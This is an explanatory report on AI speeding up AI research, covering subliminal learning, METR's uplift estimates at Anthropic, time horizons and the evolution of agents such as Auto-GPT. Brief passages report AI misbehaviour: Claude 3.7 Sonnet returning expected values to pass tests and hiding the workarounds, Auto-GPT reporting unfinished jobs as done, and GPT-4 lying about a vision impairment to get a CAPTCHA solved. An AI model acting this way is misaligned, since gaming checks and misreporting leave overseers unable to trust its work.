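Cloud and colleagues attributed the transfer to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. In that case, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights in the direction the teacher's moved, including weights that have nothing to do with numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the student acquires roughly a fixed shift in its internal activity, in a form largely specific to one model. Some traits, including a love of raccoons, could not be produced by such a shift and did not transfer.

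Tang and colleagues found that a shared starting point helps greatly but is not essential. Among students whose preference for the target animal rose above that of every comparison student, the animal's probability rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same small model. The median was 0.8 points when the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order.

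They also found transfer in on-policy distillation, where the student generates all the text and the teacher supplies only probabilities. Removing the names of animals from those probabilities sharply reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. On-policy distillation is closer to commercial practice than the number sequences are, since DeepSeek uses it to build its main models.

A teacher model can pass traits to its student without having a goal of influencing it. The model that favored owls was only continuing number sequences, and no agent planned the result. More ordinary faults can also spread unintentionally. If a grader gives slightly higher scores to confident answers, the next model will learn to sound confident, and it may later serve as a grader.

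The evidence does not yet show how serious this could be. Most of the experiments concern simple preferences, and Feng and colleagues say it remains unclear which more complex behaviours can pass between models this way. But the results make inspecting synthetic data a less reliable safety measure. A developer who reads every line of a data set and finds nothing wrong still needs to test the model trained on it, and preferably compare it with a model trained on data from a different teacher.

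### Where the new information comes from

Genewein and colleagues consider it plausible that AI is already improving its successors by making better training data. Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Some people use the term for any feedback in which better models help produce still better ones, as METR (2026) notes, while others reserve it for strong feedback.

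With a fixed set of problems and a fixed checker, the loop levels off. A verdict of "right" or "wrong" carries at most one bit of information, and less if the result is predictable. If a share p of solutions passes, the average information in each verdict is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy H of a pass-or-fail grade is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.19 bits at 97%, and zero at 100%. A model therefore learns little from having its answers graded if it solves nearly all or almost none of the problems it attempts.

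Developers can postpone this limit by finding harder problems, and models can now write some of them. Liu and colleagues describe a system called R-Zero, in which one model sets problems and another tries to solve them, and training improves each in turn. Another system, Absolute Zero, writes its own reasoning tasks and checks the answers by running code. The supply of problems need not run out in fields where a machine can check answers reliably. Mathematics and programming are the best examples, and progress in programming also helps AI research.

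The loop could compound for some time in those fields. A better model would solve harder problems, and its solutions would train a still better model. Published experiments have not shown this. STaR and the experiments with checkers all reached a plateau, and the commercial reports describe only one or two steps from teacher to student, without measuring whether each step makes the next one larger. Each turn of the loop also needs a training run, which limits how quickly one model can follow another.

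In other fields, the lack of a quick test limits the loop, as it does AlphaEvolve. For example, only trials can show which of a model's proposed drugs work, so successive models can't get better at designing drugs faster than people can run the trials.

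## Measured acceleration of research at AI companies

The best-known early attempt to measure whether AI speeds up research found that it slowed people down. In the first half of 2025, METR asked 16 experienced software developers to list tasks they planned to do on open-source projects they knew well. METR then randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each of the 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

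That result is now out of date, because the tools ran on models from early 2025. The developers also had little practice with the tools, which partly explains the result. The trial is still useful as evidence that people's own estimates of how much AI helps them can be wrong.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out zero effect.

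METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, so the data left out these tenfold gains. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

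### From lines of code to research

AI companies publish larger numbers, mostly about code. Alphabet said in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code. The Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude writes over 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its products and systems, and that each engineer produces about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier.

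Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, estimated what it does mean for the labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the research work that people get done in a given time. His simplest version uses the Cobb-Douglas form:

U = M^β

U is the labour uplift, M is the increase in code output, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is 2.8.

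This answer hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for the rest of a researcher's work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would spend less time coding, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would leave them many extra hours for everything else. If it is a good substitute, they would spend most of their day coding, and a smaller speedup would produce the same eightfold increase. Across the range Kwa considers most reasonable, U stays between 2.75 and 2.91.

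The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, real output has risen 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimates fall to around 2. People also write programs they would never have bothered with before, such as the web pages Kwa's colleagues made to display the dependencies between tasks in a project. He settles on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone in the second quarter of 2026.

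Survey estimates vary more widely. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful to them as doing everything four times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced its Mythos model, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast.

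Anthropic had used an earlier staff survey as evidence that its models carried little risk from automated research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the survey almost useless as evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR's staff examine its internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they did not ask to try the unreleased models.

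The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) reads the new trend as 29 points a year, which would put the old one at about 15.

The interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in the models' scores, not the choice of models or the method of combining the tests. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models,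 in which case the 1.4 estimate may miss some of its progress.

METR also drew on interviews and on data it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3x or 3x.

They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would have raised the pace to 1.7 times the old one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The 80% is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the share. One of them said hiring was probably the biggest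 factor.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers go faster. The company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

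Whether the true figure is above or below 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa writes that the private version put the central estimate just under 2 and said the true value might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July carried little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

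### From a doubling of progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a company must speed up its researchers by much more than a factor of two to double its progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

She starts by assuming that AI has doubled the overall pace. Progress comes partly from training with more computing power and partly from better software, and only the software side has accelerated. It must therefore have more than doubled. If s is the overall acceleration due to AI, and w is the share of earlier progress that came from software, the software side must go m times as fast:

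m = 1 + (s − 1)/w

When s is 2, m is 3 if software used to supply half of all progress, and 2.5 if it supplied two thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI has not given them more of it. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, again in a Cobb-Douglas form. If a is the weight on labour, the uplift required is:

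U = m^(1/a)

With a at one half, she squares m and gets an uplift of 4 to 9.

Cotra's last adjustment allows for ideas getting harder to find, which means the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She thinks the uplift may need to be around 10 after several months at that pace, though she calls this very uncertain. She compares it to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside, which would achieve more than hiring ten times as many people.

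The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table after the first changes one of the first row's assumptions. The table leaves out the final adjustment for harder ideas.

| Assumption | s | w | a | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles progress; software supplied half of earlier progress; labour and experiments count equally | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 9 |
| Software supplied two thirds of earlier progress | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 6.3 |
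| AI raises the pace to 1.7 times | 1.7 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5.8 |
| AI raises the pace to 1.4 times | 1.4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3.2 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.55 | 7.4 |
| Labour has a weight of one third | 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 27 |

The 1.4 in the fourth row is METR's estimate for all developers, and AI would have to account for all of it. The one third in the last row is the share of development costs that goes to salaries. An uplift of 27 is hard to believe, which suggests either that labour counts for more than its share of costs or that AI caused less than a doubling.

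Kwa cites a calculation by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which an uplift of only 3.5 would double the speed of research. The calculation uses a labour weight of 0.55 and skips Cotra's first step, so it measures research speed rather than progress in the finished models. Most of the gap between 3.5 and 10 comes from that difference and from the allowance for harder ideas.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12 in October, close to her own figure. But the staff figure came from emoji votes in informal Slack polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

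Her calculation also works in reverse, starting from Kwa's estimate. An uplift of 2.8, the simple estimate from code output in the second quarter of 2026, would make software progress 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, well short of a doubling. The uplift may have grown a great deal between spring and October, or Claude may have helped with much more than code. If neither happened, some of the acceleration had another cause.

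### Chat, autocomplete and supervised agents

These numbers don't measure how much acceleration a non-agentic model could have produced. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines of a program, and asking a chat assistant for code are both non-agentic uses. A coding agent, which tests and revises its own work, is still an agent even if a person approves every change.

Programmers had autocomplete and chat throughout METR's baseline period, which began in March 2024. Any speedup from these tools in that period is already part of the baseline pace, so the 1.9 figure excludes it. The later acceleration could most obviously be due to agents, but also to better models, which give better answers in chat too.

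Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, eight months before the trend in capabilities changed. Kwa reports that code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after that. This is consistent with agents gradually taking over the coding, but most of the rise came after the trend in capabilities had already changed.

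Work that AI does with very little supervision came later still. Lifland and colleagues mention a graph in which Anthropic sorts its research and development tasks by how far AI has automated them. Reported figures put the share that AI does under only high-level supervision at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. If those figures are right, there was almost no such work in the first five months of the acceleration, so it cannot have started the acceleration, though it could have helped sustain the faster pace over the summer. Even in August, about three quarters of the work would have involved closer human direction or no AI at all.

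The early acceleration probably came from some mix of closely supervised agents, better chat and autocomplete, and the non-AI factors that METR thought important in late 2025. The public evidence is not detailed enough to separate their contributions. METR's trials compared work done with AI to work done without it, and did not assign anyone to use chat alone. METR's assessment of Anthropic, as Bot Mutiny notes, gives no separate figures for the stages of model training.

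A trial with three groups would help: no AI, a chat window, and the same model running as an agent. Suppose it found that chat doubles code output and agents multiply it by eight. Kwa's simple formula would then give a labour uplift of 1.4 with chat and 2.8 with agents. Under Cotra's assumptions, chat would speed up overall progress by 9% and agents by 34%, before her allowance for ideas getting harder to find. These trial results are invented, but they illustrate how a real benefit from chat could fall within METR's margin of error.

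Such a trial would still miss some non-agentic contributions. A model that grades answers or rewrites training text can improve the next model without any programmer writing more code, and so can a search like AlphaEvolve that shortens a training run. These uses may account for part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

Agents therefore look like the main source of the recent rise in code output, and probably of much of the faster progress. But the progress may not have required them. Researchers without agents could still copy code from a chatbot by hand, and nobody has measured how much slower they would be.

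### The case against the doubling

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward) later than OpenAI, rather than from AI speeding up research. The best scores on the Epoch index had already begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models trained this way. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their scores accelerated by about the same amount. Nobody credited coding agents for the 2024 acceleration, because they were not yet good enough.

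This objection is partly compatible with METR's view that other factors played a large role at the start and AI's share grew later. But METR's reasons for thinking AI's share grew are redacted, so the objection is hard to answer on public evidence. Even if the objection is right, some cause for concern remains. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that if AI did not supply the extra research labour, the same research effort must be producing more progress than people expected. That would strengthen a different link in the feedback loop.

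Other sceptics attribute the apparent acceleration to a single jump, after which progress could return to a slower pace. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored far above earlier models, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that it may have used more computing power than the trend would predict. METR's confidence that training compute does not explain the acceleration counts against this view, as do the later models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump, but that Anthropic's unreleased ones rule it out. A combination of a jump and faster progress remains possible, since dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well.

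Tests with clear answers are also an imperfect guide to research. Anthropic's benchmarks have few questions left that its models fail, which makes further progress harder to detect. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with public models. This difficulty could lead to underestimates of progress as easily as overestimates.

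Anthropic has incentives both to overstate the acceleration and to understate it. When METR's report came out, the company was about two weeks from selling shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its products improve themselves. But a doubling would cross a threshold in its own safety policy, and its public statement in August was the more cautious of its two accounts. METR does not accept payment from AI companies, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though it uses their models for free. It disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose future access by criticising the redactions. People with no stake in a high number were surprised too, which self-interest does not explain. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only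 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

People who accept the doubling disagree about what comes next. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Davidson has also shortened his forecasts, but is less sure that progress would keep accelerating after such AI arrives. Over the past year, extra labour sped up research even though computing power grew no faster than before, and he thinks this rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

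The case for acceleration is weakest for open-ended research. *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing which goals to pursue. METR likewise found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

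If choosing what to try takes a fifth of a researcher's time and AI cannot help with it, AI can speed up their work at most fivefold, which is short of an uplift of ten. Researchers could exceed this limit only if quick experiments can partly replace good judgement. One researcher told METR that people used to skip ideas that would take a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them.

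## Auto-GPT and after: how a text predictor becomes an agent

Coding agents probably account for much of the recent speed-up in AI research, but the models inside them began as text predictors. Turning a text predictor into an agent takes surprisingly little. On 30 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free program that prompted GPT-4 for the next step, carried it out, and prompted it again.

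### A script around GPT-4

Suppose a user wanted a file listing the five best waterproof headphones. Auto-GPT put that goal into a prompt, along with a list of commands GPT-4 could use, such as searching the web, opening a page, running code or writing to a file. The prompt specified a fixed format for the reply, with some reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and a single command. GPT-4 generated a reply in this format, perhaps ending with a command to search for "best waterproof headphones", and stopped.

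A script then read the command, ran the search and added the results to the next prompt. A likely continuation of that longer text was a command to open one of the pages, so the script opened it and called the model again. This went on until the model produced the command that ended the task. By default the user had to approve each command, but could turn this off.

GPT-4 only produced text in Auto-GPT, as it did in a chat window. The user supplied the goal, the list of commands gave the model ways to act, and the script kept it going. The combined system was an agent because it chose a series of actions towards a goal and adjusted them to what happened. AlphaEvolve's scaffold uses a fixed rule to pick which programs to develop, whereas Auto-GPT's let the model choose each step.

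Auto-GPT was a bad agent. It often repeated searches, got sidetracked or reported unfinished jobs as done, while the user paid OpenAI for every call. In April 2023 an anonymous user told a version called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful bombs and posted about them on Twitter, but did little else.

One cause was limited memory. The standard GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens at a time, so the script had to leave out most of the earlier steps of a long task. Another was that errors compound. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it finishes a 20-step task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time, so a modest gain in reliability can turn a useless agent into a fairly good one.

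### What later models added

Developers worked on both problems. Later models could process hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, enough to include a long session. Developers also trained models to write commands in the exact format that software requires, so fewer steps failed because of trivial formatting errors.

The biggest change was probably reinforcement learning on long tasks. A model attempts a task many times in a practice environment, a test checks which attempts succeeded, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. Pre-training text mostly records finished work and includes few of the mistakes made along the way, but during practice the model makes its own mistakes and learns how to recover from them.

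Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, credits it with the gains in coding and mathematics, but adds that it is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction. Greenblatt had thought that scaling up reinforcement learning might bring very fast progress in 2025, but reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

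### How long a task an agent can finish

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's best-known measure of this progress, the 50% time horizon. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs a model in a scaffold on the same tasks and fits a curve, which one can write as:

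P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

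| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
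| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | – |

The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). A later correction (METR, 2026) cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%, so those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be a little high. The row for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January she had guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

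The last row comes from METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). If a work week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon is nearly 700 times GPT-4's and at the top of Cotra's range. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable fraction of compute spending, but growth had not slowed by November.

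The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

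Success half the time is also a low standard for work that nobody checks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figures for the best public models of early 2026 as about 12 hours at 50% success but 1.5 hours at 80%. (In the formula, β is then two thirds.) The drop is steeper than it would be if every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, in which case the 80% horizon would be nearly four hours, about a third of the 50% one. This is partly because some tasks are beyond a given model however short they are. On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers also judged at least 16% of passing runs to be illegitimate.

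Models do even worse at ordinary work, because it depends on context and has no automatic test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate time horizons on real research tasks. At 80% success, extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google. Faisal gives those two estimates as about 16 and 9 minutes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers and found none of the designs good enough to use, though the best model had improved from "clearly below the bar" to borderline within a year.

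The improvement in agents seems to have come mostly from the models rather than the scaffolds. METR retested a late-2023 version of GPT-4 with the software it used for the newest models in January 2026, and the model's time horizon was still only 3.6 minutes. Switching test systems changed o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78, a small difference compared with the gap between GPT-4 and o3. One of METR's standard scaffolds, ReAct, is a loop of reasoning and acting much like Auto-GPT's.

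### Two arguments that tools would become agents

Long before Auto-GPT, critics of Karnofsky's tool AI had argued that tools would become agents. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the argument briefly in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the means available to its owner, those means include the tool itself, which may be the cleverest thing the owner has. For almost any goal, Armstrong argued, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the tool, the better this plan looks. This step need not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated scheme that makes the tool an agent as a side effect, or an arrangement in which people constantly consult the tool and always follow its advice.

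Commenters objected that a tool, like Google Maps, does what it is asked and stops. But a program that suggests one plan and stops can still suggest a plan that turns it into an agent. A better objection is that the program would suggest such a plan only if its search included the program itself among the available resources, and if the conversion still rated as worth its risks after the owner's other interests were counted.

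People made GPT-4 into an agent within two weeks because they wanted one, without waiting for a model to advise it. One of Armstrong's commenters came closer to what happened, worrying that people would turn a tool into an agent through many small changes that each seemed sensible at the time. The argument that a model would recommend using an agent still holds in ordinary cases. A business that asks a chatbot how to handle 10,000 emails a day may well be told to use an AI agent, and that may be good advice.

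Gwern Branwen's argument, first published in 2016, is partly economic and partly technical. The economic part is that people want things done, and advice is only a substitute for that. Keeping a person in the loop also slows the system down and doesn't necessarily make it safer. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, players at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later they picked among the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes.

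This half came true. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, collects the companies' announcements from that year, including a forecast by OpenAI's Sam Altman that agents might "join the workforce". In 2026 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-6 Astra filling in a tax return and searching for an apartment.

The technical half of the argument is that agency makes a system more intelligent by letting it choose what to learn from and what to compute. Suppose a drug works above some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams. A system that learns from randomly chosen doses needs about a thousand results to find the threshold to within a milligram. A system that picks its own doses can try 500, then 250 or 750, halving the range each time, and needs only ten. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first learned to predict the moves in human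 games and became superhuman only by playing against itself. The essay also gives what it calls a trivial proof: an agent can always decline to act, so it can do anything a tool can, and sometimes more. Gwern grants that this assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

The evidence for this half of Gwern's argument is mixed. Reinforcement learning did make models much better at coding and mathematics than prediction alone had. But Gwern defines "action" so broadly that it includes attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Every modern language model uses attention, and a model with attention still maps an input to an output and stops. Gwern also held that a tool AI "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps", but STaR and its successors have since shown that a model can learn from its own output. Someone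 or something has to choose the problems and keep the correct answers, but the model doesn't have to do it.

### Barak's forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued nearly the opposite in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). A weak person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion who walks with 300 kilograms, although the forklift has no aims. Barak thinks a pre-trained language model similarly supplies intelligence to whoever or whatever uses it. By his figures, pre-training took 99.9% of the computing behind a model like GPT-3.5, and the steps that made it a chatbot were a light "adapter". He doubts that learning by acting could ever replace learning by prediction as the main source of a model's ability, because a model cannot take trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward at each one.

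A language model can in principle become more capable than the people who wrote the text it learns to predict. Someone can write "2021 = 43 × 47" after multiplying two numbers, but a model that predicts "43" after "2021 =" has to factor 2021, which is harder. This doesn't mean that training will produce a model that surpasses the writers.

According to Genewein and colleagues' account of recent training, the 99.9% figure is out of date, and the reinforcement learning phase is now about as large as pretraining. This doesn't settle which phase supplies the intelligence. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so, like STaR, it needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. Gwern likewise calls it "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". Each phase multiplies the effect of the other, so there may be no correct way to divide the credit.

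*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without agency, requiring it to answer at once without writing out any reasoning. Its 50% horizon was roughly 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 with tools and no limit on steps. The comparison is loose, since the tasks were different and included many puzzles, and Astra's training was not purely predictive. But it suggests that much of the progress since 2023 would be available to someone who only asked the model questions. A chatbot can also reason at length before it answers, which would close part of the remaining gap between half an hour and a work week.

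If Barak is right, a strong non-agentic model matters more to risk, because anyone who has it holds most of what a capable agent requires and can add the rest with a prompt, a scaffold or some light training. This holds even if its developer releases it as a harmless tool for answering questions. Controlling agents would then mean controlling access to predictors. Barak also concludes that a world of many competing agents is more likely than one dominated by a single AI, since many agents can use the same predictor. He adds that such a world might not be safer.

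If turning a language model into a capable agent now takes a lot of additional training, restrictions on agents are more likely to work. One programmer could build Auto-GPT, but large-scale reinforcement learning takes computing power that a government could monitor. Some developers may come to need less computing power, though, because they can train a model on records of another agent's successful work, as OriGent did.

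### The planning overhang

If models that only forecast and plan are already excellent when someone builds a competent goal-seeking agent, the agent can use them immediately. This unused planning ability is a "planning overhang", and it makes the first capable agent more dangerous. It could also leave people without the early period that writing about AI risk once often assumed, in which the first agents would pursue goals clumsily and people could study their failures before better ones arrived.

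The argument implies that some safety research could help agents more than people. Suppose a technique for understanding models also raises their planning from slightly below human level to slightly above it. People can already plan at human level, so they gain only the improvement beyond that, while an agent that plans badly by itself gains the full improvement. This could be used to justify slowing work on planning tools and building agents sooner, while the available predictors are still weak, but that would be a drastic response to a speculative argument and would create the systems that people are worried about.

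So far, events have mostly gone against the overhang argument, because developers did not leave predictors unused. They tried to turn GPT-4 into agents immediately, and the results were weak, a stage that should have been skipped according to the argument. GPT-4 could write fluently about plans, but Auto-GPT was not good at carrying them out. Agents then improved over more than three years, through a series of models, while people watched. The faster growth in agents' time horizons after 2024 looks a little like an overhang, with reinforcement learning drawing out abilities that models already had from pre-training. People can also use strong predictors to detect and stop a dangerous agent, so the argument needs a reason why the agent would benefit from them more.

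The overhang would be more worrying if governments banned agents for years while encouraging better and better predictors. Whoever broke the ban first would build their agent on a much stronger predictor than the one Auto-GPT used.

### Goals attached to a predictor, and goals inside one

AISafety.info's *How can progress in non-agentic LLMs lead to capable AI agents?* describes two more speculative routes. In the first, a separate agent trained by reinforcement learning uses a language model as its model of the world. The agent works like the tool Karnofsky sketched, with the language model predicting the result of each action, but the agent also carries out the best one. The agent's goal came from training and may not be the one its developers intended.

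Game-playing programs show that the design can work. DeepMind's MuZero learned its own model of chess and Go and used it to plan at a superhuman level. Outside games, a planner that searches thousands of actions will tend to find the ones its predictor overrates. Developers of the leading agents have mostly trained the language model itself to choose the actions instead.

In the second route, the goals arise inside the predictor. In the mild version, the predictor simulates a character who has goals. A model that continues a schemer's diary has to produce what a schemer would write, and if a scaffold carries out the text, the scheming has real effects. Gwern considered the worry about planning inside tools mostly theoretical until GPT-3, trained only on prediction, proved good at imitating agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?* cites a test in which GPT-4 tried to get a human worker to solve a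 CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Auto-GPT was also a simulated character, since its prompt began by giving the model an identity and a purpose. Such a character lasts only as long as the model keeps generating its text, but a loop can make the model continue.

The stronger version of the idea is that training produces a mesa-optimiser, a network that runs its own search for some objective. Predicting a grandmaster's next move may well require some search inside the network, but searching for the likeliest move is very different from searching for words that will change the reader's behaviour. A predictor that skewed its output towards some other objective would usually predict less accurately, so training would tend to remove the habit unless the network did this only where it didn't reduce accuracy. AISafety.info itself calls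 the idea somewhat speculative.

The better-documented cases of unwanted goals come from models trained with reinforcement learning to complete tasks. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem, and users complained that it hid these workarounds in other files. Such cases are evidence about what reinforcement learning adds to a predictor, but they provide little evidence about whether a pure predictor would develop its own goals.

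## Misuse of generative models for chemical and biological weapons

Some people who use language models already have dangerous goals, whether or not the models ever develop their own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's account of existential risk from AI concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power. Such a system might seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

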